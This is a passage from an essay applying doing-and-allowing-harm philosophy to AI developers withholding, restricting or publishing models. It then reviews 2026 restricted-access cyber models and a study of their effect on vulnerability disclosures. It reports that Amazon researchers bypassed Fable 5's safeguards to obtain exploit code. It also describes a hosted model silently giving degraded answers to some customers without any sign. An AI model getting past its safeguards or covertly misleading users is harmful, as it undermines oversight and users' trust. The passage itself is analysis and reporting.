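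An absence can also become part of the sequence if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. Foot's absent actor spoils the play because people expect actors to appear in their plays. If nearly every developer gave hospitals access to models like this one, the refusal in case C might resemble the actor's absence. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, doubts that expectations can matter this much. In a war zone where people are used to bombs that remove oxygen from the air, suffocation surprises nobody, but someone who sets off such a bomb still does harm. Similarly, if developers cut off hospitals so often that everyone expected it, the expectation would hardly excuse them.

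According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan holds that someone who withdraws help allows harm rather than does it if they provided the help themselves and it either needed more from them to sustain it or was not yet working. In his example, a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy does harm. If the firefighter moves it to catch several other people, he only allows the man to die.

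In case D the model was already protecting the hospital, but the developer had provided it and had to keep the servers running, so by McMahan's test closing the account only allows harm. If the model had instead found the flaw and the hospital had installed a patch, the patch would have kept working by itself, and a developer that removed it would be doing harm.

By this test, a government needs a stronger justification than a developer does for cutting off a model that people rely on. The officials whose export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline had provided neither model. If a hospital had been relying on one of them, the officials would have been in the enemy's position, though without the malice, because they would have done harm by removing aid that someone else provided. Anthropic would have been in the firefighter's position if it had closed the service by choice.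 The officials might still have been right, because doing harm is sometimes justified.

McMahan's test may also count some killings as merely allowing death. Suppose an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, the test may imply that he only allows the man to hang, though most people would say that he kills him. So owning the barrier can't always turn doing harm into allowing it, particularly if the owner also created the danger.

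A developer can also create the danger. Suppose the criminals attacked the hospital with an older model whose weights the developer published two years ago, and the developer is withholding a newer model that would have stopped them. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from the philosopher Hanna, in which a woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon. If she stays silent, she lets her earlier act become a killing. Hanna's examples suggest that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, but that she may not run over an innocent person to reach him in time. Her silence is therefore harder to justify than ordinary letting die, but easier to justify than killing. A developer that withheld the newer model would be in a milder version of her position, because it supplied the older model but the criminals carried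 out the attack.

### A third category

The hardest cases involve removing a barrier, and several philosophers put them in a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it "preventing people from being saved". He thinks it is morally equivalent to letting people die, other things being equal, but worse if the victims needed something that did not belong to the person who stopped them from getting it.

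Someone can prevent a rescue only if it would otherwise have happened. In case D the hospital was already receiving protection, and the developer stopped it. In cases A and B nobody was about to save the hospital. Case C may depend on the contract with the banks. If a bank would have checked the hospital's software as a favour, but the developer's terms forbade it, the developer prevented the bank from attempting a rescue as well as declining to attempt one itself.

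In *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, Hall (2008) calls the third category denial of resources. Hall thinks such denials are morally distinct whether or not they also count as doing or allowing harm. People have a right not to be stabbed whatever their government decides, but societies can distribute resources in different ways, so whether someone may deny a resource to a person in need depends largely on who has a right to it. Case D is clearly a denial of resources. Cases A to C probably are too, if guarding a file and turning people away counts as denying it to them.

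Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling. On their account, a person does harm if a complete causal process connects her action to the injury, as when Sue pushes a cart that rolls down a hill into Bill. Sue allows harm if the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way. She enables harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, because she has acted but no complete causal process connects her action to Bill's injury. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. By this definition, the developer enables harm in case D, and in case C if its contract stopped a bank from helping.

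Their reason for treating enabling as worse than allowing is that enablers usually "give rise to cost". Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains that the victim would have been better off if the enabler had been absent. This test works well for Bob, because if he had stayed at home the car would have gone on shielding Victor. For a hosted service, the test gives opposite answers depending on which kind of absence we imagine. If the developer's managers had all been on holiday, the hospital would have kept its account, but if the developer had never existed, there would have been no account to close. The hospital can insist on the holiday comparison only if it had some right to expect the service to continue, but Barry wanted to classify conduct without first settling who has a right to what.

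Barry and Øverland also draw on surveys in which ordinary people disagreed about cases like Sue's removal of the rock. People were more likely to say she did harm if she could easily have left the rock alone and knew Bill would be badly hurt. Other experiments described in the encyclopedia suggest that moral judgements influence whether people classify conduct as doing or allowing harm. Someone who already thinks a company is greedy may therefore describe its refusal as harming the hospital, and then cite that harm as a reason to condemn the company.

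### Publication by the same standards

Publishing the weights isn't a standard case of doing harm either, because criminals carry out the attack. The nearest comparison in Barry's article is a rich country that sells weapons to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. The seller enables the harm by knowingly providing the means, which Barry considers a particularly bad way to contribute to harm. A developer that publishes weights also provides the means, but it provides them to hospitals too and usually doesn't know who will misuse them. On this view, publishing a model and cutting off someone who relied on it can both count as enabling harm, but one may be much worse than the other, since Barry thinks acts of enabling differ greatly in seriousness.

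Several of the other theories put publication closer to doing harm. Publishing is an action, which suggests doing harm on Quinn's test. For Woollard, a series of positive events runs from the upload to the break-in. On Kamm's view, the hospital loses safety that it would have had without any help from the developer. But in the standard examples behind these theories, a boulder or a trolley comes between the agent and the victim. Here, a criminal who could have decided not to attack comes between them, and many people would mainly blame the criminal.

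On Foot's account, releasing the weights could count as either allowing or doing harm. By keeping the file secure, the developer maintained a barrier between criminals and the model. If it removes that barrier, it enables the harm that follows, which Foot counts as allowing it. McMahan's test also counts this as allowing harm, because the developer provided the barrier and had to maintain it. But the case also resembles the gallows, because the barrier was holding back a danger that the developer had made. Samuel Rickless, who normally treats removing a barrier as allowing harm, makes an exception for the gallows because nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever. By the same reasoning, a developer allows harm if it gives a slightly better tool to criminals who were already attacking hospitals, but does harm if it makes possible a kind of attack that nobody could have carried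 out before.

Doing harm still counts as doing it, rather than allowing it, even if someone else would otherwise have caused the same harm. This bears on an argument developers sometimes make, that if they don't publish a model, someone else will publish an equally good one. In Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Sassan kills Victor even though Victor would have died anyway.

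However, Barry thinks this kind of backup can make an act easier to justify. In one of his examples, ten people dump waste in a river, and any five loads would be enough to poison Sally, who lives downstream. Barry thinks Susan, one of the ten, may add her load to save two other people, because she knows it makes no difference to Sally. He thinks it would be wrong to add it if hers were the load that made the water deadly. Similarly, a weaker reason is enough to justify publishing a dangerous model if several equivalents are already public, but the developer still needs a reason.

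Publishing and withholding will both have distant effects that nobody can foresee. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this is a problem for anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Almost everything people do may eventually harm someone, so this view implies that they ought to be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that conduct needs the stronger justification only if it increases somebody's risk, as judged beforehand. On her view, a developer doesn't need that justification to publish a model that adds to nobody's risk, even if it later contributes to harm that nobody could have predicted.

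The table applies each theory to the four cases and to publication. If a verdict depends on further facts, the condition appears next to it.

| Theory | A: locked away | B: internal use | C: chosen partners | D: access withdrawn | Weights published and misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing, by enabling | Allowing; doing if it creates a new threat |
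| Quinn | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Probably doing |
| Kamm | Like letting die | Like letting die | Like letting die | Like letting die, except for protection the hospital gave up | Closer to killing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing; doing if the protection was the hospital's | Probably doing |
| McMahan | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing; doing if it resembles the gallows |
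| Hanser | Letting die | Letting die | Letting die; preventing rescue if the contract stops a bank from helping | Preventing rescue | Outside the third category |
| Hall | Probably denial of resources | Probably denial of resources | Probably denial of resources | Denial of resources | Outside the third category |
| Barry and Øverland | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing; enabling if the contract stops a bank from helping | Enabling | Enabling |

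None of these theories implies that a developer does harm merely by keeping a model to itself. But classifying a decision as doing, allowing or enabling harm doesn't settle how bad it is. As Barry notes, letting someone come to harm is much worse if a rescue would have required very little sacrifice than if it would have meant the rescuer losing both legs. Refusing may be harder to excuse in case A, where the model is idle, than in case B, where helping the hospital might interrupt the developer's own work. The developer could still cite the risk that criminals would steal the model once it was in use.

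### Who has a claim to the weights

For Hanser and Hall, and for Woollard in case D, whether conduct counts as doing, allowing or enabling harm depends heavily on who has a right to the thing that would have prevented the harm. Barry thinks ownership should not decide the category, though he agrees that it affects how serious the conduct is. Everyone already agrees that violating property rights makes conduct worse, he argues, so a definition that included those rights would assume part of what it was meant to explain. Whichever theory is right, then, it matters whether the developer really owns the model.

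The developer has a good property claim to the model because it hired the researchers, paid for the computing power and took the risk that the model would turn out to be useless. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that people's permission to refuse others the use of their belongings is much weaker than their permission to refuse the use of their bodies, and depends more on a society's conventions about what people may own and on what conditions. A company therefore has a weaker objection to sharing a model than a patient has to giving up a kidney.

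The developer's debt to public research, which the hospital might cite, is a better argument for taxing the developer, or for asking it to publish research in return, than for giving the hospital a right to the model. Universities and companies published many of the ideas behind the model, sometimes with public money, but researchers publish so that others can use their work, and a baker who learns from a library book still owns her bread. If a government had paid for the computers on the condition that hospitals could use the result, the hospital would have a claim based on that agreement as well as on need.

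Writers may have a stronger complaint, because developers train models on their writing, often without their consent. Suppose a shipbuilder takes a plank from each of ten thousand yards without asking and builds a ferry. The yards' owners deserve something, probably payment for a plank each, even though the shipbuilder did most of the work. But it would be odd if each of them could demand a ferry. The comparison isn't exact, since a writer still has her book after a developer trains on it. Publishing the weights might also make her complaint worse, by giving everyone a copy of something she never wanted anyone to build. In any case, most of these claims belong to writers, not to the hospital.

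The hospital would have a stronger case if everybody owned the model in common. A model learns from so many people's writing that it might be treated as a common inheritance, like a village's shared pasture. The hospital's claim then wouldn't rest on need, and turning it away would be more like driving off in Victor's car. But the people whom a published model would endanger belong to the same public and have the same claim. One villager can't open the pasture to every herd in the county if the others think it will ruin the grass. Common ownership would be a good argument for giving the public a say in what happens to a model, perhaps through a regulator, but a much weaker argument for a right to download it.

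The hospital's best claim rests on a contract or promise, regardless of where the training data came from. In case D, it may have paid for two years of service, or the developer may have promised six months' notice before closing an account. In case C, the hospital has no such agreement, but a law could give it a similar claim. Hall thinks rights to resources depend on how a society distributes them. If so, and a legislature required developers to offer protective models to hospitals, a developer that turned the hospital away would be denying it something it had a right to. The developer could meet that obligation through its own service and still keep the weights private.

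### Norms for designers

Woollard's work on driverless cars suggests how such a rule might develop. Nobody relates to a driverless car quite as a driver relates to an ordinary one, so existing ideas about doing and allowing harm may not settle who does harm when the car hits someone. Woollard thinks people may have to agree on when the owner, the designer or even the car counts as doing the harm. But some conventions would be unacceptable. A driverless car taking a passenger to hospital must stop for a pedestrian who can't get out of its way, even if the passenger dies because of the delay.

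Designers may also have less freedom to let a machine allow harm than people have to allow it themselves. Geoff Keeling imagines a driverless car that sees a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. It can brake and let him hit them, or drive into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard considers a version with no passengers and disagrees with his reasoning. Unlike a human driver, the empty car has no body or life to protect, and its programmers have to decide how it will respond anyway. She thinks a society could reasonably require these cars to intervene as a condition of allowing them on the road, if intervening were permissible, technically feasible and free of legal risk for the people involved.

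Woollard doesn't discuss withheld models, and the comparison works for only some of them. A developer that offers selective or hosted access already has to decide who qualifies, just as the programmers have to decide how the car will respond, so requiring it to include hospitals wouldn't force a new kind of decision on it. The locked model in case A is more like a car that has never left the garage, so a condition on using the roads wouldn't apply to it. If the condition were burdensome enough, some developers might keep their models locked to avoid it.

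## Who is protected and who is exposed when only selected users get a model

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who qualified for a model much like the one in the hospital cases. Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the ability emerged because the model reasoned better about code and worked more independently than earlier ones. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's claim that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

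Outside tests supported the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In another of the institute's tests, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

### Who got Mythos Preview

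Anthropic withheld both the weights and hosted access from the public, but it published a 244-page model card describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

Chosen organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Another 40 or so organisations that maintain critical software got access at the launch, but Anthropic did not name them. IBM said in May that it had joined. Anthropic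 promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source security.

The best argument for starting with these companies is that many others depend on them. They make much of the world's operating systems, browsers and network equipment, so a fix from Microsoft can protect a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing, if the clinic installs it.

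But most organisations with systems of their own to protect had to wait. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and Mosk lists Bank of America and Citigroup among the large firms outside the programme at its launch. European and British banks and European regulators also had to wait, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access only in June. Meanwhile, the governor of the Bank of England warned that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". In the United States, Rep. Latta's office (2026) published a letter on 13 May asking the White House's National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them.

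Chinese and Russian firms could not join. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. This ruled out Huawei and Lenovo, whereas a bank in Frankfurt could still hope to be included in the next round. Freelance security researchers had no access either.

The later models in the series have stayed restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

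### What the chosen firms gained

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the launch to measure the value of access. An international register normally lists each publicly disclosed software flaw, with the date, the software's maker and often the finder's name. Makers usually publish a fix at the same time, so a rise in disclosures is a rough sign that they are finding and removing more flaws. Mosk compared 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model at any point, over the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

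The Chinese firms are mostly smaller and disclose far fewer flaws, so Mosk compared growth rather than totals. Suppose a firm with access went from 10 disclosures a month to 30, while a firm without access went from 10 to 15. The first firm's disclosures tripled and the other's grew by half, so access would get the credit for a doubling. If $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$, the model is

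$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected every firm in that month, $A_{it}$ is 1 if the firm had access and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained. Mosk estimated $\beta$ at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as those of the Chinese firms. Before the launch, the average firm with access disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimate amounts to about 36 more.

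Most of these were not trivial, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. The firms' own teams went from finding about four published flaws a month per firm to 32, which is hard to explain unless they had a much better tool. Mosk ran the same comparison around April 2025, when there was no launch, and found no effect.

The figure of 120 per cent probably overstates the effect of Mythos Preview alone. Because Anthropic had barred Chinese firms from all its models, the 13 firms also had an advantage from Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model that went on general sale in February 2026. When Mosk adjusts for this, the estimate for Mythos Preview falls to 0.486, an increase of about 63 per cent. That may be too low, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and Mosk attributes their extra disclosures that month to Opus 4.6.

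The increase was smaller again, at about 40 per cent, when Mosk compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms from outside China that were not in the programme at its launch. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined in June. That seems sensible, since one of them, Oracle, went from about 28 disclosures a month before the launch to more than 700 a month from June to September, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had been given the model. But stopping in May leaves only two months of access to measure, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in those months.

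Even the lower estimates suggest that the chosen firms gained a lot. But these estimates may not apply to other organisations, because Anthropic picked companies with large security teams and enormous amounts of code. A small maker of hospital software might gain much less from the same access, because it would have fewer people to check and fix the flaws the model finds.

Disclosures also undercount the flaws that a firm finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Mosk's estimate comes to about 470 extra disclosures a month for the 13 firms combined. Many of the undisclosed flaws were probably still waiting for a repair. The firms repaired the flaws they did disclose about as quickly as before, but Mosk could not see whether their customers installed the repairs.

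### Where the outside researchers went

Large software makers also pay outsiders who find flaws in their products, through bug bounties. Outsiders who searched the 13 firms' code now had to compete with company teams that had Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited on at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely than before to stop reporting altogether.

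The 57 per cent fall is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code, it amounts to about one flaw fewer every two years. Part of it may continue a drift that began in 2025. But outsiders as a group sent the 13 firms about three times as many reports as before, mostly because newcomers joined in.

If experienced researchers did move, they somewhat helped the firms that Anthropic had not given Mythos Preview, by giving more attention to those firms' code when they might otherwise have been searching Google's. They may also have moved to Chinese firms' code, although Mosk's evidence for this comes from very few researchers.

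### A smaller share of a larger number

Extra disclosures could also help attackers, because publishing a flaw shows them where to look and many customers are slow to install fixes. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

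The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall by two thirds without any change in attacks. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two of them. If a better tool lets it disclose 300 and attackers still exploit two, the share drops from 2 per cent to 0.67 per cent, but the company's customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

Something like this seems to have happened. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That number showed no detectable change relative to the 26 large firms from outside China. Mosk therefore attributes the lower exploited share to dilution. A company often learns about a flaw because somebody is already using it in an attack, whereas the flaws a model finds by reading old code are usually ones no attacker was using. Adding many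 flaws that no attacker was using lowers the exploited share almost automatically.

The steady number doesn't show that Mythos Preview failed to prevent attacks either. Exploited flaws are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. For exploitation within three months, Mosk's figures imply a fall of about a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 per cent fewer to 38 per cent more. Attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before April, so any benefit may take longer to appear. The catalogues also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against one company counts the same as a flaw used against ten thousand.

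The data are at least somewhat reassuring about disclosure. The 13 firms published far more flaws, and Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional ones within three months.

### Falling behind and becoming less safe

None of this shows that the firms Anthropic left out became less safe. Mosk's method measures a gap between two groups, which can widen when one group improves and the other stays the same. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 a month to 193 after the launch, and the gap widened because disclosures at the firms with access rose much faster.

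The excluded firms may therefore have missed a benefit without being harmed. They are still at a disadvantage, because they may lose security-conscious customers to better-protected competitors. Mosk's results are evidence of that disadvantage, which is enough to make Anthropic's choice of partners a decision over shared risk. Anyone who claims that this choice made a firm less safe needs evidence that the firm's own risk of attack went up.

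That could happen if attackers who found Microsoft's products harder to break into turned to Lenovo's. Detecting this would require comparing the number of exploited flaws in the excluded firms' products before and after the launch, but the numbers are too small. In Mosk's data on exploitation within three months, attackers had used only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products, against 59 in those of the firms with access. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears later, typically 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for the 13 firms. If attackers did switch targets in the summer of 2026, some of the evidence may not appear until the spring of 2027.

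Some excluded organisations may also have become safer. Chinese companies run Windows and Linux and can install the fixes that Microsoft and the Linux developers publish. The people most at risk from the extra disclosures may instead be customers of the chosen firms who are slow to update. The number of flaws in the 13 firms' products for which anyone could download working attack code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China. A clinic that patches its computers once a year therefore has more publicly documented flaws in its systems, even though its software supplier was one of the first to get Mythos Preview. Mosk found no matching rise in exploitation in the first three months, but such a clinic remains exposed for much longer.

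This evidence concerns a model whose weights stayed private throughout. Anthropic gave hosted access to some defenders and refused it to others, and attackers, as far as anyone knows, had none. Publishing the weights would have helped Huawei's security team and every freelance researcher who could run the model, but it would also have helped criminals. Mosk's data include no period when the weights were public. People who favour open weights can fairly cite the study as evidence that a strong model helps defenders, but people who favour withholding can reply that these defenders had the model while attackers did not. Mosk expects that once attackers have comparable models, the result will depend on the relative abilities of the two sides.

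### When officials chose the users

Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing itself. Two months later, the US government began to decide who could use the newest models.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

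Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If so, the marginal risk of Amazon's finding was close to zero.

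Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but many independent experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, organised an open letter against the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures after two days (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Stamos argued that demonstrating an attack also helps a security team understand what to repair. He feared that American companies would now avoid building tools for defensive research. The signatories asked for a democratic process for making AI rules and enough time to fix problems before the government acted (Defense One, 2026).

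Critics of the order said that other models could do what had alarmed the White House, and also that losing Fable 5 hurt defenders. These claims are in tension, because defenders lost less if they could easily get the same help elsewhere. Both can still be true if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at the tasks in Amazon's report but better at the rest of a security team's work. The stronger complaint may be about Mythos 5, since the order also took that model from partners Anthropic had vetted for defensive work.

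The administration described the block as temporary. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. Officials also had some reason to be nervous. Sacks recalled that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. After that warning, Anthropic had some reason to expect a strong reaction to a report that someone had got past the safeguards.

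The restrictions soon reached OpenAI as well. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the government had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this process becoming the norm and expected to widen access within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight."

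Much the same could be said of Anthropic's list in April, which no law governed and no outsider supervised. But Anthropic can only turn a bank away from its own model, and the bank may be able to buy a similar one from OpenAI. Officials who control access to both companies' models can block the alternatives too, which puts them much closer to Sunstein and Vermeule's monarch. Officials are also supposed to answer to the public in a way that a company is not, and Trahan complained that in this case they hadn't.

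The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Also on 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a short list of American organisations, all vetted defenders. Fable 5 had more safeguards but stayed off for several more days, which makes sense because it was open to anybody. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the controls on both models ended on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

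Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It admitted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some defenders who regained access to Fable 5 therefore had a slightly less useful tool than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them before release.

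### Two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

Google avoided a similar dispute by restricting its own model first, without being ordered to. At the end of September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon but offered it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. It also gave the US government early access. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* notes that Washington set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models after the June restrictions.

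The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 13 October, Google opened the model to everyone, including businesses, scientists and ordinary consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). This is hosted access only, and the weights remain private.

In two weeks, a security team can use a new model to find flaws but can rarely repair them. Mosk's data include flaws that outsiders reported to the Glasswing firms through a large disclosure programme before Mythos Preview arrived. The firms repaired only 28 per cent of those within 90 days. So experts who used Argon to find a serious flaw on the first day would often have been unable to get it repaired before the general release. However, Google trains the public version to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks, so the vetted experts' head start may last longer than two weeks if attackers can't get past the refusals.

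Google also runs a standing early-access scheme, with different priorities from Glasswing's first list. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as the defenders Google wants to reach first. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the scheme has more than 650 partners, who get priority access to a specialised security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Other Google cloud customers can scan their code with Google's publicly available models. A hospital would be much more likely to qualify for this scheme than for the launch of Glasswing, but it would still need staff who could act on what the model found.

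## What outside researchers lose without the weights

Anthropic and Google designed their early-access schemes for organisations with systems to defend. The schemes do little to help scientists study why a model behaves as it does, or test whether someone could train its safeguards away. Most scientists, like the freelance bug hunters who had no access to Mythos Preview, can use only what a developer offers the public, unless the company grants them more access or they study an open-weight model instead.

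### What each kind of access allows

Most outsiders test a model by sending it prompts and studying the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than this. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks, retrain the model and examine its internal workings. With the developer's data, code and test records, they can also look for mistakes in how the model was built. Casper and colleagues discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards for such audits, so they weren't asking developers to publish everything.

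Prompts are enough for some research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of access can support. If a hosted model writes a proof that anyone can check, researchers can confirm that it has this ability without the weights. Its usual behaviour is harder to establish, because the developer may change the model. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since removed both of those versions of GPT-3.5 from its service, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on them.

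A hosted service may also add hidden instructions, filters, a search engine or a calculator to the model. If one company's service does better at arithmetic than another's, an outsider can't tell whether the company has trained a better model or connected an ordinary one to a calculator. A service that returns only text also hides the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know those probabilities. She can ask the model how confident it is, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that its reply may not match the probabilities it computed.

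If a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, a researcher can test whether the model's refusals survive further training. But the developer can reject the researcher's training examples or limit the training methods, so the test may measure the developer's screening more than the model's safeguards. This matters a great deal if the developer later publishes the weights, but less if they stay private, because criminals then face the same screening unless they steal the weights.

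Researchers who hold the weights can retrain the model however they like, trace how it arrives at an answer, and keep a copy so that others can repeat the work exactly. Michaelov and colleagues think some questions about internal computation also require the training data or code. Researchers may also lack the hardware to use the weights fully. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would fill 41 specialised chips. At their price of $25,000 each, those chips would cost about $1 million, compared with $200,000 for the chips to run the model. Cheaper methods adjust only a small part of a model, sometimes with worse results.

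### Which models researchers use

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) directly measures what scientists choose. Zackary Dunivin searched about 21 million articles for ones whose authors had used a language model in their research, rather than just mentioning one or using it to polish the text. He found 157,446 between January 2023 and June 2026.

He then separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that used several. Single-family papers are more likely to use a model as a tool, for example to sort survey answers, while multi-family papers are more likely to study the models themselves. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2 per cent of multi-family papers included at least one. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 per cent of single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026.

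A lot of research already runs on open weights, and many researchers who could have used them preferred a hosted model. But Dunivin counted papers, so neither figure measures how many studies never happened because a developer kept its weights private, such as a study by an outside scientist who wanted to trace a calculation inside Claude.

Dunivin warns against treating the rise of open weights as evidence that researchers have embraced open science. Among papers that use a single model family, Chinese families account for 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices, and Alibaba's Qwen alone for about half. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 to 8.6 per cent of single-family papers between 2025 and 2026. Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after adjusting for date and field. Cost, language and what colleagues already use may explain many of these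 choices better than a wish to inspect the weights.

### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026, researchers learned that a company might also deliberately make its hosted model's answers worse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page safety document that it would weaken the model's help with building frontier AI. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in open-model researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reproduces the original wording. If a customer asked about the infrastructure for training very large models, for example, Anthropic might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. The customer would still get an answer, with no sign that Anthropic had made it worse.

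Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the original text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company is enforcing this rule because it might otherwise speed up developers whose systems pose similar risks without similar safeguards. The company says it is uncertain how severe this problem is.

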